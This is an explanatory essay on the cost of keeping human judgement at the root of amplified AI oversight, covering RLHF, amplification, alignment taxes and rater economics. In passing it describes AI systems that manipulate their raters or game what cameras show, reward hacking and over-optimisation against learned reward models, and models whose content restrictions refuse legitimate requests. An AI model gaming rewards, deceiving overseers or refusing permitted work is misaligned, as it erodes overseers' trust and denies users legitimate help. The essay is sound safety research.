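# The competitiveness cost of keeping human judgement at the root of amplified AI oversight

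## Amplification and the human at its root

Amplification is a way of training AI systems. A person answers questions or judges answers with help from AI models, and a new model then learns from what they produce together. This is meant to let people supervise work that they could not judge alone. But the process still needs a person's judgement, which is slower and more expensive than a machine's, and a rival developer may decide not to wait for it. How much competitiveness does a developer lose by keeping the person, and can it still keep up with its rivals?

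This worry dates from the start of the research programme. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of researcher Paul Christiano's plans that he endorsed as reasonable, describes the aim as building assistants "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and an unaligned system is one that does not try to do what its operators want. The pressure has since become concrete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to an economic shift towards feedback from AI models and towards self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and argues that this makes human feedback harder to rely on as a corrective.

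### Why training needs a judge

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting to a signal that marks some outputs as better than others. Sometimes a program can supply the signal, as when the rules of Go settle who won. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which set out the amplification method, calls this an algorithmic training signal and observes that most useful tasks lack one. A person can fill the gap by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it, but not when the task is "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do such a job nor take in enough of it to judge. Waiting for results is too slow, because data on the long-term health of a transport system, for example, arrive with a delay of about ten years.

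Developers may instead use a proxy reward, an easily measured score that usually correlates with what they care about. User satisfaction, for example, might stand in for long-term benefit to society. But a system optimized strongly enough for satisfaction ratings may manipulate the users who give them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to put human judgement into the training signal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied RLHF to Atari games and simulated robots. The paper ruled out having a person score everything the agent did, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Its method runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts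 it to collect as much predicted reward as possible. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip. A second network, the reward model, predicts the reward and is trained so that its scores account for the person's choices.

"Account for" has an exact meaning here. Let R(A) be the sum of the scores that the reward model gives to the moments in clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then

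P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the two sums are equal, the predicted chance that the person chooses clip A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if clip A leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even when the right choice is obvious.

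People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. So a few human choices already shape many machine-generated signals without amplification. But people still have to be able to tell which clip is better. That is easy for a backflip but hard for a hundred-page city transport plan, and amplification is meant to help people judge work like the plan.

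### One question, two rounds

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) has the simplest notation. M is the model in training, H is a human, and Amp(M) is the amplification step, in which H answers a question with access to M. In the distillation step, developers train M to imitate the answers from Amp(M), so that M alone can quickly reproduce what H and M worked out slowly together. H then gets the improved M as an assistant, and the cycle repeats. The paper also separates the affordability of a training method from the usefulness of the finished system.

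Suppose the question is whether a city's plan for a new transport system is sound, a variation on an example in the amplification paper.

In round one M knows next to nothing. H reads the question and acts for the first time by choosing subquestions: whom would the system serve, what would it cost, what could go wrong? M's replies are mostly noise. H sets them aside and acts a second time by writing an answer unaided, probably a thin one. H also works through easier questions from the same stock, such as what a comparable line cost elsewhere, and does well on those. Nobody acts during distillation. M trains on the questions and answers and picks up the easy ones first. (Christiano and his co-authors described an M that starts out random. A developer today would start from a pretrained language model, so round one would be less barren.)

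In round two H again chooses the subquestions. M can now estimate the plan's cost about as well as H could alone in round one, because that is what M learned to imitate. H now has three usable answers, and combining them requires most of the judgement. For example, H may have to decide whether a cheaper route is worth the saving if it serves the outer districts badly, and how large a risk of overrun the city should accept. Data on construction costs can't settle these questions. In the next distillation M learns how H weighs such things, along with how to estimate costs. The hope is that M acquires the goal and the competence at the same time.

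If each question has three subquestions and imitation is perfect, the thought behind each answer grows quickly with repetition. An answer in round one contains one person's worth of thought. Round two has four, the person plus three imitations of round one, and round three has thirteen. By round ten the figure is 29,524, while the living person still asks only three subquestions and gives one answer per question. In practice, imitation is not perfect. In the paper's experiments, the accuracy of the human-plus-model stand-in fell slightly with each extra level of difficulty, since one right answer at the top needs several right answers underneath.

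If the cycle ran forever with a perfect learner, M would reach a point where imitating Amp(M) no longer changed it. Paul Christiano calls that limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a person who answers questions by handing subquestions to other people, who can each hand subquestions to more people, and so on. Hubinger notes that reaching this limit would take infinite data, model size and training time. HCH is still useful because it describes the method's target, and if the tree of people would answer badly, the target is bad however well M copies it. HCH is the limit only when M is trained by imitation. If developers instead train M to win the approval of Amp(M), which is more like RLHF, the limiting tree has approval-seeking models between the people, and Hubinger considers it much harder to guarantee anything about such a tree.

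Amplification has two close relatives, debate and recursive reward modelling. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents that have learned narrower tasks help a person evaluate the next, more capable agent.

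### What makes the human the root

Actual training uses H less than the transport example suggests. In the amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestion H would ask next or what final answer H would give. Four processes run in parallel. In the first, H works through a sample of questions with M's help, and software records every decision. In the second, H′ trains on those records. In the third, H′ takes H's place and works with M to produce many question-and-answer pairs. In the fourth, M trains on those pairs. Only the first process needs a person, but it can't stop early, because M's replies change as M improves and H′ has to learn how H would react to the new ones. To reduce H's work further, Hubinger allows M to fill H's role for a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when M is confident.

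Most of the signals in such a run come from AI, but the human is still at the root. Root human judgement consists of the human decisions from which every other training signal in the process derives, however many AI steps lie between. H′ and M produced each pair that M trains on. H′ learned from H's transcripts, and M's earlier replies came from earlier pairs with the same origin, so every pair traces back to H. The definition doesn't depend on the proportion of human signals, which could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

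Whether the final result still reflects H's judgement is a separate question. Leike and colleagues list it as an open question whether one agent's mistakes grow in the training of the next, or whether a well-designed process can dampen them.

The amplification paper argues that a human is needed at the root because nothing else in the process defines a good answer. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, improves through a very similar loop, with search in place of the human helper, but there the rules of the game determine the winner. For the transport plan, a good answer is defined only by the way H puts the pieces together. The paper acknowledges that, given an external measure of quality, an AI could search for whatever worked best and no person would need to propose subquestions. The case for the human is therefore strong only where no reliable check exists. On this argument,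 a developer working mainly on tasks with good automatic checks has little to lose by dropping the human from those tasks.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five puzzles, one of which was finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-coded algorithm in H's place. M learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The algorithm had to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per puzzle, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. This is decent evidence that the input needed at the root can be small compared with the training it supports. But the puzzles split into parts by design, and the algorithm always split them correctly. Christiano and his co-authors say the results don't show whether humans can break up real tasks.

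### A ladder of human involvement

The human's part can shrink by degrees, and it helps to have the degrees in order, from most human work to least.

1. **Judging every output.** A person scores everything the model does in training. This is the option that the RLHF researchers dismissed as prohibitively expensive, and it serves mainly as a baseline.

2. **Judging a sample.** People compare a small share of the outputs and a reward model scores the others, as in RLHF. Each judgement still requires a person who can evaluate a complete output.

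3. **Judging only subquestions.** People look at pieces and never at the whole. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, did this with novels. A program cut each book into passages, a model summarised the passages, and the same model then summarised the summaries until one was left. Labellers wrote or compared summaries at single points in this tree without having read the book.

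4. **Writing principles that AI judges apply.** People set down standards in words, and an AI model compares outputs against them.

5. **No human judgement during training.** Automatic tests, or AI judges without any human-written standard, supply every signal.

Fully automated oversight means training in which no person judges outputs during the run. It includes the last rung, and also the fourth when nobody checks the AI judges' decisions. Real projects use a mix of these rungs.

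Amplification needs the third rung, and the book experiment is a rare case of real people working on it. Wu and colleagues estimate that having someone read the entire book for each judgement would cost over 50 times as much per data point. The summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. The test was also easy, since the program did the splitting and every piece was the same kind of task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that methods of this kind assume a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. In hard research, some pieces remain difficult to judge, such as how much a given experiment matters to a conclusion, and experts disagree about them. How often that happens is an open question, according to the paper.

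A value representation, a stored stand-in for human judgement, makes the lower rungs possible. On the top rung, each judgement is used only once. A reward model stores a trace of human judgement in a network's weights, a set of principles stores it as text, and H′ stores a record of how a person splits questions and weighs the answers. Training can then draw on the stored version millions of times without using more human hours. Leike and colleagues see another advantage in separating what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it, because developers can examine the reward model apart from the agent.

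The stand-in holds only what people put into it, though. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed, a case of over-optimisation. Fresh human feedback during training can correct the reward model as the agent finds loopholes. At least for learned reward models, then, it is risky to collect human judgement only once, before the agent is trained.

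Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", including in constitutional AI, where AI judges apply written principles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, go further and argue that no system serving human purposes can do without such judgement. They define an "anchor" as the point where reference information and human-authorised standards enter a system. An anchor can move from the run to the design stage, or from an operator to an automatic verifier, but they argue that people must still authorise the goal and any change to it.

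Their argument rests partly on a small proof. If two runs leave identical records and only one has drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. The proof seems right, but it shows only that outside information is needed, not who or what must provide it. Their own example is a reference to a paper that may not exist, which a machine can check by searching the literature. The need for people comes from the other part of the argument, about who has the authority to set goals, and it follows almost directly from restricting the subject to systems that serve human purposes.

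A developer on the bottom rung therefore still relies on human decisions, since somebody chose the tests. But the developer has given up human judgement of outputs during training, including the chance for a person to notice halfway through that the tests reward the wrong thing.

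## What it means for an overseen system to be competitive

A developer has a reason to drop human judgement only if keeping it costs something. AI safety researchers call this kind of cost an alignment tax, meaning the extra cost of an aligned system compared with the best unaligned alternative. It can include developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance, according to *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate.

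At one extreme, there is no alignment tax: the aligned system does everything the unaligned one does at the same cost, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, aligning the system destroys all its performance, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system, however much they are willing to spend. According to LessWrong, real cases are likely to fall somewhere in between.

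The earliest use of *alignment tax* recorded in Wiktionary is from a talk Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. The reading list on EA Forum dates the talk to April 2020, which seems to be when the text came out. The list also includes a February 2017 piece by Yudkowsky on how much development time alignment adds, so the idea is at least two years older than the phrase's first recorded use.

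Christiano sees two ways to deal with the tax. One is to pay it, which requires companies or governments willing to bear the extra cost, or an agreement that lets a group of them share it. The other is to reduce it, by doing more research on algorithms that are easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. A developer that keeps human judgement at the root pays the tax by hiring judges and waiting for them. Amplification tries to reduce the tax by getting more supervision out of each hour of a person's time.

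Jan Leike, who co-wrote the recursive reward modelling paper, breaks the tax down further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written around the time of ChatGPT's release. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. Human judges can add to all three.

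Leike converts a performance tax into money by asking how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to regain its old score. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers but only on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, not the 40% Leike gives, because nine tasks in ten still use one unit of computing power and the tenth uses four, for an average of 1.3.

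Percentages can mislead here because people use them in two different ways. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a scale from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that nobody knows how to build a safe AGI at all. For Leike, a tax of 100% doubles the cost, which may be bearable.

The tax can even be negative. InstructGPT was OpenAI's early version of its GPT-3 model with RLHF added. In human evaluations, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had worked examples to follow. The smaller model is also far cheaper to run. Leike points out that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may make a model refuse legitimate requests. It also sets InstructGPT against a raw pretrained model, which hasn't been trained to be helpful and which most customers would not choose. The result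 could be quite different against a better rival.

### The rival sets the price

Christiano addresses this difficulty by using a few specific rival designs, each possibly unaligned, as benchmarks that an aligned system has to match. The further the aligned system falls short, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on alignment and risk using a system that may be unaligned.

One of these benchmarks borrows its training loop from AlphaZero and has three parts, which developers train in parallel. A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe after each action. A reward model learns from people's scores for sequences of actions and predicted observations. A policy, helped by estimates of how promising each position is, searches for sequences that would score highly. People keep scoring the sequences that currently look best.

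Christiano thinks that such a system, with powerful enough networks, could plausibly outcompete humans by a wide margin. He also thinks it would be dangerous, because it searches for sequences that look good to people, and controlling what the cameras show may be easier than improving the world in front of them. He hopes to build something nearly as good as this benchmark that does nothing terrible.

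This "unaligned" benchmark includes human judges. A developer who compares amplification with it would count the extra time people spend working with AI assistants, but the basic cost of having people score things largely cancels out. A rival that trains only on automatic tests has no such cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the automated rival spends 100 units on a project, the benchmark developer spends 110 and the amplification developer spends 121. The tax on amplification is then 10% against the benchmark and 21% against full automation. Someone deciding whether to keep the human needs the larger number, provided the automated system does the same job. If it only scores well on its own tests, the automated rival is spending less to make a worse product.

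### How the cost grows with the system

A single percentage is also a poor guide to the cost next year, when the systems will be larger. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (Christiano, February 2017) instead sets a condition on how the cost grows. The ideal is aligned AI that is as efficient and capable as anything developers could build by other means, with no additional engineering for each new field and no restrictions on technique. The precise requirement is slightly looser. An alignment strategy succeeds if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that the share of resources needed for alignment research and run-time overhead falls as AI systems become more powerful, "converging towards 0".

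These made-up numbers illustrate how much the extra cost of alignment depends on the pattern of growth. Each cell gives that extra cost and, in brackets, its percentage of the unaligned project's cost.

| Pattern of the extra cost | Project of 100 units | Project of 10,000 units | Project of 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: always 50 | 50 (50%) | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (0.005%) |
| Sublinear but rising: 5 times the square root of the project's cost | 50 (50%) | 500 (5%) | 5,000 (0.5%) |
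| Proportional: always 10% | 10 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Growing: the project's cost to the power 1.5, divided by 20 | 50 (50%) | 50,000 (500%) | 50,000,000 (5,000%) |

An additive cost easily meets Christiano's requirement. The square-root cost also meets it because, although it keeps rising, the rest of the project grows faster. A constant 10% cost fails, even though it starts out as the lowest in the table. The additive cost, fixed at 50 units, is higher than the 10% cost until the project reaches 500 units, so a small developer could reasonably prefer a method that Christiano would reject.

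Elsewhere Christiano sets a harder target: a modest additive overhead that depends on neither the difficulty of the problem nor the capability of the AI. He expects the amount of human feedback needed to depend on how much complexity people's preferences add to the difficulty of the task, so occasional human corrections to a reward that is easy to obtain might be enough. He says this is not certain to work.

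There is only a little evidence that real alignment costs stay fixed, and it is old. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He adds that most of the work did not depend on model size, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. If so, the same work would add only 0.5–2% to the cost of a model ten times as expensive. In practice, according to Leike, developers spend more on aligning larger models, because an expensive model justifies a bigger team. A developer under pressure could choose not to, however.

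A more serious problem is that the same work may not be enough for the next model, so a cost that is fixed within one generation of models can rise in the next. Leike expects current techniques to fail once models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, which is the situation amplification is meant for. Christiano similarly says that methods that don't scale need new alignment research to keep up with every advance in the underlying learning. That might be affordable if the research stays small compared with spending on capabilities, but he thinks it is easy to be too optimistic about this in advance.

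*A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* quotes Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, in which a character compares a cautious project in new territory with a careless one that has the same people and tools. She estimates that the cautious project will take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. At that minimum, the delay is proportional for projects of up to four years, so a two-year project would take an extra year. For longer projects the delay is additive and stays at two years, so a ten-year project would take 20% longer. The estimate is an informed guess that isn't based on measurements, and the character calls even this a very optimistic lower bound.

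If AI speeds up every part of development except human review, review will take up a growing share of the total time, even if reviewers work as fast as before. For example, a two-week review of each model would be 4% of a 50-week development cycle and 40% of a 5-week one. Hiring more reviewers shortens the delay only where they can work in parallel.

### How much tax is tolerable

Christiano suspects that society has enough ability to coordinate, and enough safeguards, to cope if aligned AI were 10% more expensive than its rivals, or "maybe even twice as expensive", though he gives no calculation for this. He still wants researchers to aim for no overhead, because he suspects that many designs whose inefficiencies look minor would turn out to be completely impractical.

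For commercial products, Leike thinks a much smaller performance tax, even 10%, might be prohibitive where no one enforces alignment standards, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and spread more widely. Leike calls this only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways, so it is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

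Christiano can therefore imagine accepting a tax ten times the size of one that Leike thinks might make a product fail. They seem to differ more in their assumptions about other developers than in their views of AI, since Christiano is counting on some coordination between developers and Leike is describing a market without it. The tolerable tax therefore depends on the rules rivals face as well as on the method, and the same amplified system could be viable under a common standard but unsellable without one.

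Leike also says a far larger tax would do little harm in AI systems used for alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If the computing power for that research cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise that cost to 11%, which a developer could probably afford. Depending on the numbers, Leike thinks a system ten or even a hundred times as expensive to run could be acceptable here. However, the performance tax on each new generation must not be much higher than on the last, or the taxes compound. Delay still matters, because research is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

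### An affordable method and a useful product

A developer can fail by running out of time or money before the system is finished, or by finishing a system that nobody needs. Hubinger assesses these two risks separately. Training competitiveness means that a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

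Imitative amplification, the version in which M learns to copy Amp(M), could pass the training test and fail the performance test. Training is affordable if people's answers are cheap to collect and M learns quickly from them. But the method aims at HCH, the tree of people who hand subquestions to one another, and Hubinger allows that such a tree might be unable to reproduce intuitive flashes of insight. If hard scientific problems need those flashes, the system will be inexpensive and faithful to its overseers but unable to solve those problems. He expects the method to perform competitively if suitably trained people can always split a task they can't do into easier ones that they can.

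A system can also be capable enough but take too long to train. Hubinger considers a plan to train agents by reinforcement learning in complex environments that reward cooperation and honesty, some of which might involve the real world. The resulting agent could be good at everything its customers want, but the developer might still lose the lead while collecting experience, particularly if the features that keep the environment aligned also make it harder to simulate.

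Amplification has training risks of its own. Hubinger thinks imitating human language will probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control, so robot developers would have more to worry about than developers of research assistants. He also examines a version in which a person, helped by an earlier copy of the model, periodically inspects the new one for deception. If training tends to produce models too opaque to pass the inspection, the project stalls even if paying the inspectors costs little.

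The training test depends on how large a developer's lead is, so the same method can pass for one developer and fail for another. Leike reports that the alignment pipeline for GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and that by the time he wrote, reusing data and code had cut a comparable job to about three. A developer with a six-month lead would have lost all of it to the nine-month pipeline but only half to the three-month one.

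Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance, cost and date, whereas Hubinger's training test combines cost and date. Kokotajlo thought that amplification did decently on date and less well on cost and performance. One reader saw no reason to expect poor performance, since the method aims at a system that can do anything useful that a person with a lot of time could do. Another comment in the discussion gives the target as matching rivals on cost and performance to within about 10%, but leaves open whether that is possible. The discussion also raises the possibility that schemes may trade off cost against date. Some come with clear instructions but need enormous computing power, while others are cheap to run but need a long period of adjustment and cautious testing.

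An aligned system only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart would be hopelessly uncompetitive as a product, but Christiano argues that it could still serve as the overseer that trains an efficient one. Customers would use only the trained system, so the overseer's inefficiency would affect only the parts of training that needed its judgement. Distillation divides the work in the same way, so the performance test applies only to the distilled model.

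### Whether the standard is too strict

Byrnes calls an alignment tax of 0% a "pipe dream", partly because AI with humans in the loop is slower and more expensive than AI without them. He still wants the tax to be as low as possible, and he especially wants to avoid the extreme where safe AGI can't be built at any price. He was replying to a post about whether certain alignment techniques are competitive, and he asked its author whether the underlying worry was instead that the techniques would work only up to some level of capability. In that case, the tax might be small up to that level and total beyond it, so a low tax today would offer little reassurance.

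Byrnes is surely right that human oversight can't have zero overhead, at least compared with an automated rival that does the job equally well, because people take time and expect to be paid. But Christiano's 2017 requirement is only that the overhead shrink as a share of the total. Slow, expensive people can meet it if the number of hours they must work stays roughly constant while everything else grows. The requirement fails if people must judge a fixed proportion of an ever-growing volume of work, or if each judgement takes longer as the work gets harder. So the disagreement is about how many human hours a stronger system needs, and knowing that people are slow doesn't settle it.

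A commenter on Christiano's post objects that its demands for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable are very hard to satisfy and may be unnecessary for a good outcome. Christiano plans to aim for something sufficient for a good outcome and relax the demands only after finding a fundamental obstacle. If the demands are impossible but nobody can show it, researchers might spend years looking for a system they know to be robust, when the systems they could actually build would have been robust enough never to fail catastrophically. The commenter doubts that conceptual thinking will often reveal such obstacles, but isn't very confident, because it has been very important in a few cases.

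Christiano answers in the post that it is easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive but very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive one will fall short. If an alignment method forbids a certain training technique, it is obviously uncompetitive in general, since the technique might turn out to matter, but nobody can say whether the system will lose 5% of its ability or most of it. Someone who settles for "probably good enough" is therefore guessing at the size of the loss, and Christiano thinks people tend to guess too low. The larger the loss, the harder it becomes to get every developer to accept it. He adds that he knows of no fundamental obstacle to meeting the demands, and that if there is one, understanding it would help people design institutions to cope with it.

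This is a good reason to prefer research on methods whose costs should shrink. It is less helpful for the commenter's own example, robustness, where researchers may never find proof. Costs are easier to check, at least for systems that already exist. A developer can count the hours people spent, add up their wages and measure how long the training run was delayed. A company choosing how to train its next model needs those figures, because it can't work out how many people to hire just from knowing that a method is "plausibly competitive".

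## What human judgement costs in time and money

The financial cost of human judgement depends on the total hours people spend judging, and the delay depends on how often training has to stop and wait for them.

Let n be the number of judgements, h the hours each one takes and w the price of an hour. If everything else in the training run costs C, then

extra cost = (n × h × w) / C

For the delay, let r be the number of rounds that have to happen one after another, d the wait in each round and T the length of the run without any waiting. Then

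extra time = (r × d) / T

Rounds of judging have to happen one after another when people need to see how the model behaves after learning from their last answers. Within a round, everyone can judge at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer wants 100,000 expert judgements of one hour each for a 60-day run that otherwise costs $1 billion. That is about 50 person-years of work. At $100 an hour, the experts' pay comes to $10 million, or 1% of the cost of the run. If the run pauses two days for each of ten rounds of judgements, it takes 20 days, or 33%, longer.

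Hiring more raters affects the costs in time and money differently. Suppose one day of each two-day wait is spent on briefing raters, checking their work and updating the model, and the other on judging. 1,250 raters can finish a round's 10,000 judgements in an eight-hour day.

| Raters | Wait per round | Delay over ten rounds | Extra time | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 3 days | 30 days | 50% | $10 million |
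| 1,250 | 2 days | 20 days | 33% | $10 million |
| 2,500 | 1.5 days | 15 days | 25% | $10 million |
| 10,000 | 1.1 days | 11 days | 19% | $10 million |

Hiring more raters doesn't change the total pay, because the total hours stay the same, though the overall cost would probably rise in practice because a larger pool is more expensive to recruit and train. The delay shrinks until there are 10,000 raters, one for each judgement. After that, the developer can shorten it only by running fewer rounds or reducing the turnaround between them.

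Waiting can also cost far more than the raters do. If the computers cost as much idle as busy, 20 idle days would add about $333 million to this run. But the developer could presumably use them to serve customers during the wait. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic treats its computing power as one resource shared across training, research and customers, and that customers want more of it than the company has.

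A developer can also let training continue while people judge. In the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, the agent kept practising while people compared clips of its earlier behaviour, so the formula would overstate the delay there. But the judgements then apply to an older version of the agent, and the longer they take to arrive, the less they reflect its current behaviour.

### An hour of human time in 2017

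Those experiments set a very low baseline for both time and money. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. Each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) reported in *Learning through human feedback* that a person had to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

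OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers spent longer, two hours, writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the robot trained on it moved less elegantly.

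The low cost depended on people giving feedback throughout training. When they gave it all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes kept the rally going without trying to score. DeepMind later trained agents in a simulated world in repeated cycles, updating the reward model with new human feedback each time, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new video game AIs learn from humans*. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the amount of human feedback and still need to collect it in several rounds. In 2017, Leike and colleagues already thought that comparing several thousand pairs of clips would be too much for real-world problems.

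Each judgement has since come to take much longer, because AI systems now work on real-world problems. An AI agent may spend hours changing a piece of software. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that an attempt at an advanced training task already produced a transcript of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and that this would soon reach 500,000. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 500,000 tokens is 375,000 words, which would take 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

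Fewer people are qualified to judge the result, too. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe suppliers that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. If each of the 900 backflip comparisons had taken one of these experts an hour, at $100 an hour, the total cost would have been $90,000. That is still a small sum for a large developer, but it covers the comparisons for only one skill.

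### What developers pay now

Pay varies widely with expertise. *Feeding the machine*, an account of the data industry first published by The Verge, reports pay of around $30 an hour at Surge, a large supplier of human feedback. ForkLog reports that about 20% of contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI and others, earn over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120. It also reports a forecast of $150–250 for top experts. Developers pay more than these rates because the supplier takes a share.

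Much of the money now goes into building tasks that a program can grade. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI, and describe a market for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in an environment has an instruction and a grader, typically an automatic test or an AI model with a marking scheme. Several interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A complicated software task occasionally costs $20,000. Exclusive use of a task or environment costs four to five times as much as non-exclusive use.

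The cost of building a task is spread over many graded attempts. Erdil and his co-authors assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run and that the developer uses the task in five runs. Over those 320 attempts, the human work of building the task costs between about 60 cents and $6 per attempt. Paying an expert $100 an hour to spend an hour grading each attempt would cost $32,000, which is 16 to 160 times the price of the task. This difference is a large part of why full automation is attractive.

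The comparison makes the automatic grader look better than it is, though. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, as a top concern. One supplier said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". A researcher also pointed out that programs that pass the same tests can differ in how well they are designed. A person reviewing the code might catch both problems, though people also make mistakes.

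Public figures on total spending are rough. *The invisible labor of AI*, an entry for the Online Journalism Awards, gives an estimated cost of $10 billion a year for data and workers. Its wording seems to attribute the whole amount to one supplier, Mercor. The amount is more plausible as an industry total, since Surge reportedly took in just over $1 billion in 2024 and Hornstein and Weinberg put Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion.

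ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025. The Decoder reports that the company expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year, which would put human data at about 11% of training costs. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on all research and development, and human data is closer to 5% of that total.

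Anthropic's figure is in the same range. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments the following year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing power for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 8% of a year's computing total.

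These percentages are only a loose guide to the cost of keeping a human at the root. They include software that a fully automated developer would also buy, and they leave out employees who judge outputs in-house. But they suggest that developers can already afford a lot of expert time. At $100 an hour, $1 billion would pay for 10 million hours, a hundred times as many as in the example above.

Christiano required the extra cost of alignment to shrink as a share of the total. OpenAI's plan, as ForkLog reports it, would raise spending on experts and environments by about 50% a year, to $8 billion by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), OpenAI's spending on computing power triples each year. If both rates continued, the share spent on experts and environments would fall by about half each year. That would meet the requirement on paper, but a falling share might also mean that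 developers are supervising too little.

Erdil and his co-authors expect the share to hold steady instead. They estimate that the computing power for one task will cost $480 per run and $2,400 over five runs, and that a developer who saves money on the task will waste much of that computing power on poor training. They therefore predict that spending per task will rise in proportion to spending on computing power. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it has an interest in the conclusion. They price computing power at what customers pay for it, which may be well above what it costs the developer.

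### How much judgement each action can get

These costs matter most if people can still judge the work when they have enough time. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that oversight often involves an AI that takes too many actions for people to investigate them all, though a person could eventually understand any one of them. He considered this situation more central than the one often imagined in discussions of oversight, where an AI is so advanced that no person could assess what it does, as in the amplification paper's examples of tasks beyond human scale. In the situation he describes, methods such as amplification would be useful mainly because they provide better oversight for each hour of human time.

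When an AI adds a feature to a company's software, a reviewer has to decide how good the change is and whether it introduces a security hole. That may mean reading the surrounding code, the tests and the record of what the AI tried. The reviewer doesn't need to know the best possible way to add the feature. Some actions are hard to judge on their own, such as a single left turn in a maze, but the reviewer can look at where the whole route ends and how long it took.

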